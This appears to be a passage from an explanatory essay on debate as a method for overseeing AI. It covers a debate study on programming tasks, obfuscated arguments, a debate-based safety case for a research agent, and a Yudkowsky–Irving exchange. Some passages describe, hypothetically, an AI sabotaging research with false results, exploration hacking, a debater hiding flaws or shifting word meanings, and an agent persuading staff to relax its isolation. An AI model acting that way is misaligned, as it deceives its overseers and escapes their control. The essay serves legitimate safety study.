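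Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who also saw the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. At least on the programming problems, more computation alone didn't explain the benefit either, since a second proposer arguing for its own solution didn't close the gap.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the first pairing's gain from 14 points to 7.3.

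The study also doesn't test obfuscated arguments. Nobody told the proposers to lie, so wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes, and the critics could choose which side to take. Unlike an obfuscated argument, a wrong program often has a short refutation, namely one input that breaks it. Elasky and colleagues say the obfuscation concern doesn't directly apply to their protocol. Their finding about rebuttals may not apply to recursive debate, which needs later rounds to narrow the dispute. They also measured only verdicts. If developers trained a proposer on those verdicts, it might learn to write solutions whose flaws the critic misses.

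A direct test would need false conclusions whose flaws the experimenters know but the debaters can't find. For example, the experimenters could plant one error in a very long derivation, give the derivation to a dishonest debater without saying where the error is, and tell the honest debater only that the conclusion is false. They could then compare the judge's verdicts on these flawed derivations with its verdicts on sound ones of the same length. The models Guan and Hou trained were too small for such a test.

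Empirical disputes add the problem of missing evidence. Elasky and colleagues recount that Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains from debate when only the debaters could see the relevant text, and that the advantage weakens when the judge can read it too. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from showing the judge new evidence. In the caffeine dispute, an opponent could present such evidence with access to all 20 courses, but not with the paper alone. For flawed research, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate brought little or no gain over a lone judge.

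Debate may still help find errors in the tests that a machine verifier runs. On a different set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, the debate transcripts exposed cases where the tests didn't match the task descriptions. A test runner would have missed these mismatches because it only checks programs against the tests it is given. Elasky and colleagues used the transcripts to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

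### Obfuscation as an assumption in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It addresses the danger of sabotage, for instance through false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre and use the agent's paper only if it survives several debates in a row.

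The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

With an error rate of 1%, about ten in a thousand answers would be wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume that each wrong answer does as much damage as the setting allows.

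Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. To support it, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every path, which would take far too much computation to run. If this process mostly finds the truth, and debate gives nearly the same answers, then debate also mostly finds the truth. But the full process would expose a hidden flaw that a debate along a single path could miss. Buhl and colleagues therefore list "no obfuscated arguments" as a key assumption of the safety case and say that a proof is needed that the debate protocol satisfies it. They expected prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished, to provide one.

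That protocol also assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the inputs wouldn't change the imagined process's answers. The safety case has to include this claim, but Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support it, so they left the space for its evidence blank.

In this account, the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. That works when an agent writes papers that staff can discard. It is less helpful when a supervisor must decide by a deadline whether to release a system, because the decision is due with or without an answer.

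The sketch has other gaps. One is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could give one word different meanings in different subclaims, as in the iceberg debates. Buhl and colleagues expected that getting good human judgments at the leaves would be among the hardest parts. They didn't think anyone could yet build a strong argument for safety on the sketch, but hoped that further research would change this.

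A proof checker could confirm that the four claims together imply safety. But the claims are about a trained model, a data centre and the people who run it. If the agent persuaded staff to relax its isolation, the fourth claim could be false even if the proof had no errors.

### How far Yudkowsky and Irving disagree

Researchers disagree about whether oversight methods can become good enough in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving argued about this for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Irving worked on both the original debate proposal and the safety case, and is now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution.

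Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state beliefs, and the listener held a hand low for little disagreement or high for a lot. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

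Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a theorem about debate can't refute it. Even if a protocol had a perfect proof, a company would still have to train the models as the theorem requires, keep them isolated, and accept "no answer" when a competitor might not.

On policy, Yudkowsky and Irving are closer than this exchange suggests. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and calls for an aggressive policy response. Irving is more hopeful about the research but doesn't conclude that companies should carry on at full speed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one leading company stops work on more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and products. If others don't pause in response,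 the company resumes training.

That last condition matters a great deal if Yudkowsky is right, because MIRI expects continued development with the same methods to end in extinction. If Irving is right, a company may have used the pause to improve its oversight. Experiments on current models can inform this dispute only if much stronger models will behave similarly, which is another claim about the world that no machine verifier can check.
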